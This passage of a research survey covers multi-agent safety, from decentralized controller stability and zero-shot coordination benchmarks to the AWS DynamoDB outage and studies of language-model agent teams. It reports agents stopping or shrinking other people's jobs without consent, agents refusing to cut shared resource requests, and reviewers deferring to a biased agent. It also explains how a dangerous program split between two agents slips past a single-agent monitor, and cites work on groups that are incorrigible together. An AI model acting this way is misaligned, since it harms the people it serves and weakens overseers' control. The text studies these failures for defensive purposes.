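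The proof works because each limit between a pair of agents, such as a minimum distance, is enforced by at least one agent. A limit on a total, such as the number of vehicles in Zheng and colleagues' central area, does not divide into limits between pairs, so the proof would need a further argument to cover it.

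## Combining agents that were trained in different teams

The learning methods described so far train and test agents in the same team. An agent may later have to work with partners from another team that learned the same task equally well.

Suppose two agents control a quantity $x$ that doubles at every step unless they push it back:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 2x + u_1 + u_2$$

In team A, the first agent applies $-2x$ and the second does nothing. In team B, the roles are reversed. Both teams bring $x$ to zero in one step. If the first agent from A works with the second agent from B, their pushes add up to $-4x$ and the next value is $-2x$. If the other two agents work together, neither pushes and the next value is $2x$. Both mixed teams double the size of the error at every step.

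In this plant, the two active agents fail together even though each would pass a test alone, since either can bring $x$ to zero without help. If every team instead splits the work equally, each agent applies $-x$ and any mixture works, even though one of these agents alone could only stop $x$ from growing.

More generally, suppose the first agent applies $-ax$ in team A and $-bx$ in team B, and the second agent in each team supplies the rest of the $-2x$. When A's first agent works with B's second,

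$$x_{\text{next}} = (b-a)\,x$$

Mixed teams are therefore stable if the two teams' shares differ by less than 1. If the shared reward depends only on $x$, a team has no reason to prefer one split over another. A small penalty on the square of each push would favour the equal split, because the squares add up to 2 for two pushes of size 1 and 4 for one push of size 2.

### Stable teams separated by unstable ones

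Team A could gradually hand its work over to the second agent until it became team B, remaining stable throughout. In some other systems, every gradual change from one stable team to another passes through unstable settings. Feng and Lavaei, in *On the Exponential Number of Connected Components for the Feasible Set*, prove that the stable settings of separate controllers can form many disconnected regions. The stable settings of a single controller that measures everything and sets every control input without restrictions always form one connected region.

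A simplified two-agent version of one of their examples is

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + k_2x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -k_1x_1$$

Agent 1 measures $x_1$ and moves $x_2$, while agent 2 measures $x_2$ and moves $x_1$. Errors grow or shrink at the rates that solve $s^2 + s + k_1k_2 = 0$, so the system is stable exactly when the gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ have the same sign. A team with gains of 1 and 1 is stable, as is a team with gains of −1 and −1. If the two teams swap partners, each new pair has gains of opposite sign, and its errors double about every 1.1 time units. Moving from one stable team to the other requires at least one gain to pass through zero, where the system is not stable.

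The number of regions in this family grows at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, so there are at least 2 with two agents, 5 with four and 89 with ten. *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping* (2019) tests a four-agent case by starting from 1,000 random settings and gradually improving each one. The searches ended at five different solutions. Independent training runs could also end at different solutions.

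We can also use the stability conditions for that case to check mixed teams. If we take one team from each of the five regions and fill each of the four positions with the corresponding agent from any of the five teams, we get 620 mixed teams, of which 516 (83%) are unstable.

However, disconnected regions do not always prevent mixing. In another of Feng and Lavaei's examples, each gain must be either below −2 or above 1, whatever the other gains are. Two such gains give four separate regions, but if each agent sets one gain, any mixture of agents from stable teams is also stable. Mixing fails when the acceptable range for one agent's gain depends on another agent's gain. This can happen within a single region, as in the plant that doubles at every step.

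More natural damping can reduce the number of regions. Feng and Lavaei (2020), in *Connectivity Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Static Decentralized Controllers*, prove that a highly damped system has only one region, however the controllers divide up the measurements and levers. In the four-agent case, modest added damping left a single solution. Different training runs are then more likely to agree, although a single region does not guarantee that they will.

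### Choosing a lever with a stranger

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn its value, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they earn nothing.

Two players who train together can settle on any of the nine levers worth 1. But two strangers who have each settled on one of those nine at random match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The nine levers differ only in their labels, so a player can't work out which one a stranger prefers. The lever worth 0.9 is the only one that both can single out, and if both choose it, they earn 0.9 every time. A player who is unsure what the partner will do should still choose it if the partner has more than an 11% chance of choosing it and would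 otherwise pick among the nine at random.

Ordinary training doesn't lead agents to choose the tenth lever, because a pair that already earns 1 would earn less by switching. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed a training rule called other-play. As Muglich, Forkel and colleagues explain in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), it randomly relabels the game for each agent in every training episode, using only relabelings that leave the game itself unchanged. An agent that favours one of the other nine levers then meets partners whose choices are spread across all nine, so it earns more by choosing the tenth.

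Some games have no such unique choice, but the players can use what happens during play to coordinate. Muglich and colleagues describe a two-round game with three identical levers, in which the players earn 1 each time they choose the same lever. The best rule for strangers is to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat the choice, and if they don't, both switch to the lever that neither has used. They match one time in three in the first round and always in the second, so they earn 4/3 on average. With only two levers, this reasoning fails because a pair that has matched could safely either repeat the choice or switch, and two separately trained agents may have learned different rules.

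### Hanabi scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Cross-play tests agents from different training runs together, while self-play tests agents from the same run. If $J$ is the average score, the cross-play score of two-agent teams A and B is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)\big]$$

Much of the early work used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Muglich and colleagues compared three ways of training, with five separately trained agents for each:

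| Training | Self-play | Average cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-play with learned transformations | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict the differences in cross-play. With ordinary training, the typical mixed pair scored close to zero.

In the second row, the researchers supplied all 120 ways of relabelling Hanabi's five colours. This helped only partly, because teams can differ in more than which colours they use for which hints. In the third row, each agent learned its own set of transformations. Its training procedure first produced several good teams, then searched for ways to change what they observed and did without lowering their score. Training with partners altered in these ways prepared the agent for a wider range of conventions.

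### Unfamiliar situations and incompatible conventions

A mixed team can fail even when its members' conventions are compatible. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so the other player, Bob, can always work out which animal she saw. But a Bob who trained with one Alice has seen only the bulbs she tends to light, and he fails when another Alice lights different ones. A Bob who trained with a randomly behaving Alice got perfect scores with everyone.

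Gessler and colleagues then measured how much of the problem comes from such unfamiliar situations in a larger game, Overcooked, where two agents cook soup in a small kitchen and share a reward for each delivery. They trained ten agents separately on each of five kitchen layouts. They also trained a second group that started its practice games from situations recorded when agents from different runs played together. These agents still practised only with their own partners, so they could not agree on conventions with agents from other runs.

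On two layouts, ordinary agents already worked almost as well with strangers. The table shows the scores on the other three:

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Extra situations: self-play | Extra situations: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

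Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the gap between self-play and cross-play to unfamiliar situations. That fits the result on Forced Coordination, where the extra situations shrank the gap from 61 points to 8. Across the three layouts combined, though, they removed only a little over half of the gap, and on Coordination Ring 71 points remained.

OvercookedV2 is designed so that familiarity alone is not enough. Only one agent can see which recipe to cook, and the team loses points for delivering the wrong dish. On two of the six new layouts, the informed agent can take a penalty to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. On two others, the agents learn whether a dish was right only after delivering it. On the last two, the partner has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the informed agent uses.

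With their own partners, ordinary agents scored roughly 145 to 195. The table gives the average cross-play scores:

| Source of information | Ordinary | Extra situations | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button, simple layout | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Button, ring layout | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Delivery result, simple layout | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Delivery result, wide layout | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
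| Partner's cooking, simple layout | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Partner's cooking, wide layout | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Fictitious co-play trains one agent with a pool of partners saved at different stages of their training. It was the only method that scored above zero on every layout, but its scores were low.

On four layouts, ordinary agents scored below zero when paired with agents from other teams, which is worse than if both had stood still. Recordings showed that teams had learned private signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, some agents stopped working and others kept delivering the wrong dish.

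The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can shrink because self-play gets worse. When Muglich and colleagues tried their learned transformations on one OvercookedV2 layout, the gap nearly disappeared, mainly because the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The average cross-play score rose only from 7 to 16.

### Training for partners an agent has never met

Newer methods vary training more so that an agent cannot rely on one partner's habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the environment instead of the partner. Agents practise with copies of themselves in a huge range of randomly generated kitchens. An agent that has learned only to "move to the third cell from the left" will fail in most of them, so it has to learn the task itself.

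The first test was a small game in which two agents must move to different target squares. Agents trained on varied versions of the game scored 0.93 with partners they had not trained with, in a version they had never seen, against a practical maximum of about 0.96. When the researchers added a second pair of valid targets, the score fell to 0.40. That was still better than 0.25 for fictitious co-play and 0.08 for ordinary training, but it shows that performance can fall sharply when there are more ways to succeed.

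In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues' agents also did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on a single kitchen, despite never training in the five standard test kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, the two methods that varied only the partner scored zero. But adding randomly behaving partners as well as varying the kitchens reduced the average cross-play score in the standard kitchens from 131 to 28, possibly because the agents needed longer training or larger networks.

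Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners without changing the environment. They penalise the partners for approaching randomly chosen situations, so the partners must find other ways to do the task. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, without knowing which situations carried a penalty.

In one test, four agents start in the centre of a grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and each team can learn a different one.

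| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990 | 77 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 |

This is strong evidence that agents can do well in both self-play and cross-play, at least in a task where they can see one another and change course. On Overcooked, state blocking also had the highest cross-play score on each of the four layouts where partners mattered most. But on Counter Circuit, its score still fell from 246 in self-play to 168 in cross-play.

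Jha and colleagues found that training in varied kitchens beat fictitious co-play, but in Kang and colleagues' tests it did worse on three of the four layouts. Even for ordinary training, Gessler and colleagues measured a cross-play score of 138 on Forced Coordination, while Kang and colleagues measured 10, although the self-play scores were almost the same. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies, but each study also tuned and tested its own method.

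Another approach is to identify the partner's strategy during play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) sorts a pool of training partners into groups that work well with one another and trains a specialist agent for each group. A separate network observes a new partner, predicts what the partner is trying to do, and selects the specialist for the group the partner most resembles. This method matched or beat a single agent trained with the whole pool on six of seven Overcooked layouts, and on all seven when agents could see only part of the kitchen.

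The agent needs time to observe its partner, so it starts with a randomly chosen specialist. In Overcooked, a wrong choice loses a few deliveries. In the plant where an uncorrected error doubles at every step, five steps with the wrong specialist would make the error 32 times as large.

### Lost points, collisions and blocked ambulances

Most cross-play tests measure how many points a mixed team loses, not how much harm it does. A low score could mean that two agents kept waiting for each other or that they repeatedly did something dangerous. Negative scores in OvercookedV2 reveal some active mistakes, but the penalty is for serving the wrong soup, not for dangerous behavior.

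Jha et al. and Kang et al. both counted collisions when agents cooked with people. In Jha et al.'s study, agents trained in varied kitchens had the fewest collisions, but another method, E3T, earned a higher score. E3T trains an agent with a partly random partner and teaches it to predict the partner's actions. Jha et al. observed that their own agents often moved out of a person's way, even when this lowered their score. Choosing the highest-scoring agent in this study would have meant accepting more collisions.

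Kang and colleagues counted collisions per delivery with 40 participants. State blocking had the fewest collisions and the highest score. Both studies measured collisions between an agent and a person, so they do not show how often separately trained agents would collide with each other.

A simulated driving experiment from 2025 comes closer to a real safety failure. Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. GPT-4 Vision described each traffic scene to the two models, which then chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

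Each driver followed a rule that works when everyone nearby follows it too, so this is a clear example of conflicting conventions. But the published comparison used untrained models, not two drivers who had learned the same country's rule, so the fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the failures. The experiment was also small, used models that are now old, and gave the drivers no chance to agree on a side first.

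## Software and language-model agents acting on one shared system

A program may have permission to change a database record, start a computing job or book an appointment. Several programs often have the same permission, so one can completely undo what another has just done.

### Two programs updating one record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, and many of its services depend on its database, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the addresses of working machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently in different locations, so updates continue if one fails.

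On 19 October 2025, two Enactors emptied the directory entry for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the order of their actions:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor reached the DynamoDB entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
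4. The second Enactor finished its updates and deleted all plans much older than its own, including the one now in use.

The entry then contained no addresses. None of the Enactors could repair it, so engineers had to do it by hand.

Neither Enactor would have caused this failure alone. The slow one would have applied its plan late, and the fast one would have deleted only plans that were no longer in use. InfoQ (2025) reports that AWS blamed a latent defect in the automation. That is fair, because another Enactor could act between the check and the update, but testing one Enactor would not have exposed the defect, however long the test ran. Delay mattered here, as it does in a shower with a long pipe, but one badly timed action was enough to cause the failure without any oscillation.

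DynamoDB's errors lasted just under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14 hours. According to InfoQ, the operations that failed included launches of new virtual machines. Some load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, still had connection errors the following afternoon.

### Five agents on one server

Agents can also overload a resource that any one of them could use safely. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five language-model agents a simulated server with a capacity of 20 units per round. Each agent had a different job, such as producing images or code, and could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server cut them all. With a total of $S$, an agent that requested $x$ received

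$$x\left(\frac{20}{S}\right)^2$$

A request for 8 units from one agent is well within the server's capacity. If all five agents request 8, each receives only 2, and half the capacity is wasted. If each had requested 4, each would have received 4.

The agents had to do their own jobs well and keep their total requests within the limit. The server ran more efficiently when the agents' instructions put the shared limit first, but they still did not avoid the cuts completely. Huang and colleagues observed that some agents refused to reduce their requests and left it to the others. Refusing can benefit an agent, because if the other four request 4 units each, requesting 8 instead of 4 gives it 5.6 units and leaves each of the others with 2.8. The agents therefore only partly shared a goal. Each set of instructions ran for only five rounds.

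### One coordinator or an agent for each person

A larger study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), compared teams of agents with a single agent doing the same work. It tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model did every task. The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in which several people shared a limited resource, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served everyone. In another, each person had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. In a third, the separate agents had no direct way to communicate.

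The scenarios covered four tasks:

- **API key:** Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for language-model use that was too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** Four programmers wanted to add corrections to shared code before a deadline, with only one or two machines to test them.
- **Clinic:** Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic. An agent had to book each one in time and find a new appointment for the patient who lost a place.
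- **Personal assistant:** Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one of them made a specific request.

Each agent served a different person, and the requests competed, so this was not a direct test of agents with a common goal. It is still relevant because the requests left room for compromise and the researchers scored the result for the whole group. They also chose requests that the models could handle individually, so the losses should come mainly from poor coordination.

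The table compares the coordinator with separate agents that could exchange messages. The first two rows give the percentage of the best achievable value, and the clinic rows give the percentage of successful bookings.

| Task | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
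| Clinic, facts over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In the personal assistant task, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team. Teams without messages did worst in the API key task, with 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

### Missing priorities

In one API key scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (short pieces of text), but the budget was 100 million. If the agents started every job and shared the budget equally, each job would get about a third of what it needed, and unfinished jobs scored nothing. Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams tended to score lower when they used more tokens on unfinished work.

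Many agents also never acted, especially in larger teams. The share that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores, so choosing agents by score alone would favour those that interfere.

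Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the Claude teams' scores at every size. With a lead instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

Agents in the merge queue also lacked agreed priorities. When separate agents merged two corrections, they put the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time, while the coordinator did so at least 97% of the time. Teams reached 97% of the best value once the agents and a lead knew the release manager's order of priority and the lead told the agents which correction to drop. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the order. Much of the loss therefore came from not having an agreed order of priority, and a team can have one while keeping its agents separate.

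### Information that arrives but does not help

When a patient's facts arrived over several calls instead of one, the clinic teams' success rate fell more than the coordinator's. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team's rate fell from 93% to 57% and the coordinator's from 97% to 93%.

But sharing the facts was often not enough. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient whose facts were scattered in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messages could even lower the success rate. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without messages and 70% with them, although both kinds of team could read shared patient notes.

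Telling the teams to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised their success rate from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. These rates are higher than the coordinators' 84% and 74%, but the coordinators did not have the new instructions, so the comparison does not show that teams are better.

The personal assistant task had a timing problem like the one at AWS. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or made the booking. But the message reached that agent's working text in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. The agent honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message had arrived in time, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

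Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the rule. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference. A remedy that works for one kind of coordination failure may do nothing for another.

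Most of these scores measure lost value, not danger. The cases closest to real harm are the missed urgent appointments and nine personal assistant scenarios in which someone had a safety need, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator also did better than the team in those nine scenarios.

### Agents that pass work down a line

Huang and colleagues also tested agents that work on one task in sequence. When GPT-4o was working alone, it always asked for clarification if a request was ambiguous. When they used the same model in chains of agents that booked travel or placed trades, it never asked, though they ran each of the four scenarios three times. One travel planner chose a Springfield without asking which one the user meant.

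This may be weaker evidence than it looks that a safe agent can become unsafe in a team, because the first agent in each chain read the user's own words and had already failed to ask when the other agents began to act. Its assigned role may explain the failure better than interaction does, and testing that agent alone in the same role could have detected it.

A medical example gives better evidence that agents influence each other. One agent recommended the correct treatment, and another, which the researchers had made biased, recommended a worse one. An auditor and a final agent then reviewed the case and chose the correct treatment in all ten runs. When their instructions described the biased agent as highly experienced, they chose the wrong treatment in all ten, even though the instructions also warned that authorities could be wrong. One agent was unsafe from the start, but whether the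 reviewers corrected it depended on how their instructions described it.

In a third test, three agents turned a technical report into an advertisement, and only the first saw the report. Another language model rated the inaccuracy of each advertisement from 1 to 10. The averages for five products were between 5.7 and 7.3, scores that on this scale cover missing restrictions and serious errors. Errors may have grown from agent to agent, like the slowdowns in a line of cars, but the model rated only the final text.

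### Two harmless abilities that combine

Agents can also be unsafe together without any delay, misunderstanding or shortage. Suppose one agent can read confidential records but cannot send anything outside the company. Another can send emails outside but cannot read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first can pass files to the second.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of case into a theorem. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be two abilities and $f$ a forbidden result, with a single rule that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. The closure of a set of abilities, written cl, is everything that can be reached by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

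$$\text{cl}\{u_1\} = \{u_1\}, \qquad \text{cl}\{u_2\} = \{u_2\}, \qquad \text{cl}\{u_1,u_2\} = \{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

The agents are each safe alone but unsafe together. No smaller example exists, and the rule must require both abilities. If every rule required only one ability, we could trace $f$ back to a single starting ability, and the agent with that ability would already be unsafe alone.

Spera, who has a provisional patent on a way of checking for such combinations, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians and security researchers already knew about the effect. Of 900 recorded tasks analysed from two public collections, 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. This shows that such steps are common in ordinary work, but not how often they lead to harm.

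Unlike an unstable loop, this mechanism doesn't require either agent to react to the other's corrections, and lowering a gain would not help. Removing an agent also has a different effect. In Spera's model, taking abilities away never makes a safe team unsafe, whereas the retuned pair of controllers became unstable when one valve reached its end stop. The game in which two high levers lost 30 points is a closer match, because the harm required both actions.

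Checking a known team is easy in this model because it only requires combining all the agents' abilities, applying the rules and seeing whether $f$ appears. In practice, the main difficulty is knowing all the rules.

Spera also says that it is computationally hard to decide whether a dangerous combination is minimal, meaning that removing any one ability would make it safe. This appears to be a mistake, since we can check by removing each ability in turn and recalculating the closure. Listing every minimal combination can still take very long, because there may be enormously many.

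### A message that makes a safe agent dangerous

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a similar result using messages. For each number $k$, agent $\alpha_k$ sends $k$ and stops. Agent $\beta_k$ runs a dangerous program if it receives $k$ and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, because $\alpha_k$ never runs a program and $\beta_k$ never receives a message. Together, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are unsafe exactly when $i = j$. The message travels only from $\alpha_i$ to $\beta_j$, so again there is no feedback.

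No list of approved agents can therefore specify which pairs are safe. The list would have to include $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_2$ because they are safe together, and $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$ for the same reason. But it would then also allow $\alpha_1$ with $\beta_1$, which is unsafe.

One objection is that $\beta_k$ is plainly dangerous, and a tester could discover this by sending it every possible number. Franco and Gershenson's second example avoids this objection by splitting a dangerous program into two parts. The first part disguises the input by doubling it and adding an odd number, and the second part reverses this and does the rest of the program's work. Neither part behaves exactly like the dangerous program on every input, so a monitor that sees only one agent and looks only for exact matches lets either part through. But the second part contains almost the whole dangerous program,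 so a monitor that also looked for close matches might stop it.

Checking the whole team is possible in principle if its memory and running time are limited, but it can take too long. Ten agents that can each be in 100 states have $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, joint states. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking a team can belong to a class of problems with no known fast general method, even when each agent is simple enough to check completely.

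These proofs show that safe agents can form unsafe teams, but not how common such teams are. Groups can also lose other safety properties. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be corrigible, meaning they accept human correction, yet be incorrigible as a group.

### Few tests on plants, buildings and grids

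It is hard to find tests in which separate language-model agents each run one part of a plant, building or grid. *Grid-Agent* (2025) uses a team of language-model agents to bring simulated power networks back within their limits. The agents divide up the work on each problem, and the system tests their solutions in isolation before applying them and can automatically reverse a change. These precautions are sensible, but they make the results weak evidence about agents that act independently.

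Most of the evidence from real use in buildings comes from one office programme. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, reports that the programme achieved energy savings of 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks. People stayed involved in control, and energy savings do not show whether several independent agents would be safe together.

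Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train teams of agents to control voltage on local grids with many solar panels. According to *GridAnchor* (2026), this training teaches agents to act well but does not verify the messages they send one another during operation. A well-trained agent could therefore make a harmful adjustment in response to a false message.

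## Ways to make separately built agents safe together

Most methods for making separately built agents safe together come from work on controllers, cars and robots. Some weaken the coupling between the agents. Others limit what each agent may do, so that any agents that keep to their limits are safe together. Testing the whole team can find problems that these methods miss, but the effort required grows quickly.

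### Decoupling

Decoupling puts a converter between the controllers and the levers. Each controller asks for a change in its own quantity, and the converter works out which lever movements will produce that change without affecting the other quantities. In *Interaction*, Åström and Hägglund base the converter on the inverse of the table of settled gains. For their two-lever plant, where $y_1 = u_1 + 2u_2$ and $y_2 = u_1 + u_2$, it turns the controllers' requests $v_1$ and $v_2$ into

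$$u_1 = -v_1 + 2v_2, \qquad u_2 = v_1 - v_2$$

Substituting these gives $y_1 = v_1$ and $y_2 = v_2$. At every positive gain, the converter stabilizes this pair of loops, which diverged without it.

The cancellation is this complete only because both levers act on both quantities at the same speed. In most plants they don't, so a converter based on settled gains cancels the coupling only for slow changes. Åström and Hägglund modeled a distillation column that still had strong coupling after decoupling. To reduce it, they cut the controllers' integral gains to a quarter and their proportional gains to about half. This made the accumulated error after a disturbance four times as large as in an uncoupled loop.

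The converter also needs accurate gains and working levers. If lever 2 in the example plant sticks, a request from controller 1 moves only lever 1, which pushes $y_1$ the wrong way. Decoupling therefore makes each controller depend on levers it did not need before.

Two agents can cause problems by doing the same job. Åström and Hägglund simulated two motors that turn one shaft, each with its own integral action. The shaft's speed determines the total torque the motors must supply, but nothing determines how they share it. After a brief sensor error in one controller, the speed recovered, but one motor was left carrying much more of the load while the other acted as a brake. A test that measured only the speed would have missed this. The remedy is to use a single controller with integral action and divide its output between the motors in fixed shares.

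### Running loops at different speeds

If one loop is much faster than another, the fast loop settles before the slow one has moved far. The engineer can then tune the fast loop as though the slow loop's lever were fixed, and tune the slow loop as though the quantity the fast loop controls were constant. For two loops on a plant that is stable without control, this works if the relative gain is positive and the loops' speeds are far enough apart.

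Making each loop slower than the one before means that some quantities are controlled slowly, and the slowdown multiplies with each added loop. If each of ten loops has to be five times slower than the one before and the fastest responds in one second, the slowest takes about 23 days to respond.

Slowing down cannot help when the relative gain is negative, because the slow loop's lever then has the opposite effect once the fast loop has settled. The engineer has to pair the levers with different quantities. Slowing down can also be harmful in a plant that is unstable without control. In the plant whose error doubles at every step, the error grows if each of the two agents corrects less than half of it.

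Agents can also cause harm when they act on outdated information. In the AWS outage, the slower of the two programs did the damage because its check was out of date by the time it acted.

### Limiting each agent's gain

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, gives a limit that designers can apply to each agent separately. Here an agent's gain means the largest factor by which it can enlarge any incoming signal, measured over the whole signal. If two agents are each stable and form a loop, the loop is stable when

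$$g_1 g_2 < 1$$

If both gains are 0.8, a disturbance of size 1 comes back as at most 0.64, then 0.41, then 0.26, so the sum of the returns stays bounded. The theorem also covers nonlinear agents and agents that change over time, provided their gains never exceed the limit. That makes it attractive for learned agents, although finding a reliable upper limit on a neural network's gain can be difficult.

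Gains of 2 and 0.6 fail the test because their product is 1.2. But failing does not prove that the loop is unstable. Suppose both agents smooth their responses over about one unit of time, and the second agent's output opposes the first agent's input. The errors then satisfy

$$(s+1)^2 + 1.2 = 0$$

Both solutions have a real part of −1, so the errors die out. If the second agent's output reinforces the input instead, the 1.2 changes sign and the errors double about every 7.3 time units. The theorem cannot distinguish these two cases because it does not account for the direction and timing of the returning signal.

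The limit also becomes tighter as agents are added. If each of $n$ agents responds to the sum of the others' outputs, a common gain below $1/(n-1)$ guarantees stability. A gain of 0.8 meets this limit with two agents, but the limit falls to 0.5 with three and about 0.11 with ten. A controller with integral action cannot meet any such limit, because a constant error makes its output grow indefinitely, so its gain is infinite. The µ interaction measure avoids this problem by limiting the response of each complete loop instead of the controller's gain.

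### Agents that cannot add energy

Passivity is a different limit that allows large gains but restricts timing. A passive component can never give out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has taken in since. For a controller, the "energy" taken in is its input multiplied by its output, added up over time.

The opposing pair with gains of 2 and 0.6 passes this test. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the agents' outputs, then

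$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 - 2x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + 0.6x_1$$

Define the stored energy as $E = x_1^2/4 + x_2^2/1.2$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot{E} = -\frac{x_1^2}{2} - \frac{x_2^2}{0.6}$$

The terms that contain both outputs cancel because each agent takes in the energy the other gives out. The total energy can therefore only fall, and the same argument works for any positive gains.

The guarantee also requires everything that connects the agents to be passive, as power lines, transformers and capacitors are. The wind turbines in Texas were not passive, because their controls fed energy into the line's oscillation. An impedance scan can check whether a single plant is passive by looking for frequencies at which it supplies energy to a voltage ripple instead of absorbing it. Delay is the main practical obstacle, because a controller that is passive for slow swings can react too late to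 a fast one, pushing in the same direction and adding energy to it.

### Contracts

A contract limits what an agent may do and states what it may assume about the others. Suppose two agents share a resource with a capacity of 100. Limits of 60 each would let them use 120 in total, while limits of 50 each would keep them within capacity. But if one agent needs 70 and the other needs 10, the first has to stop at 50 even though the resource could meet both needs. Limits of 70 and 30 would avoid this waste, but somebody has to know the agents' needs in advance or let them renegotiate.

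Contracts that depend on each other need careful wording. Suppose each of two agents promises to keep its use below 50 if the other does. If both use 60, neither has broken its promise, because neither promise applied. A sound version requires each agent to keep to its limit at the next step if the others have kept to theirs so far. If all the agents start within their limits, no agent can be the first to exceed its limit without breaking its promise.

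The investigators recommended a similar arrangement for Spain's grid, in which the operator would keep the voltage below one limit and generators would stay connected up to a higher limit.

A contract protects only the quantities it mentions. For example, limits on a shower's flow and temperature would not stop it from emptying the hot-water tank.

### A following distance that prevents collisions

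Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed a contract for driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car cannot guarantee its own safety, because other cars could surround it and drive into it. The contract instead aims to ensure that no car following the rules causes an accident, so there would be no accidents if every car followed them.

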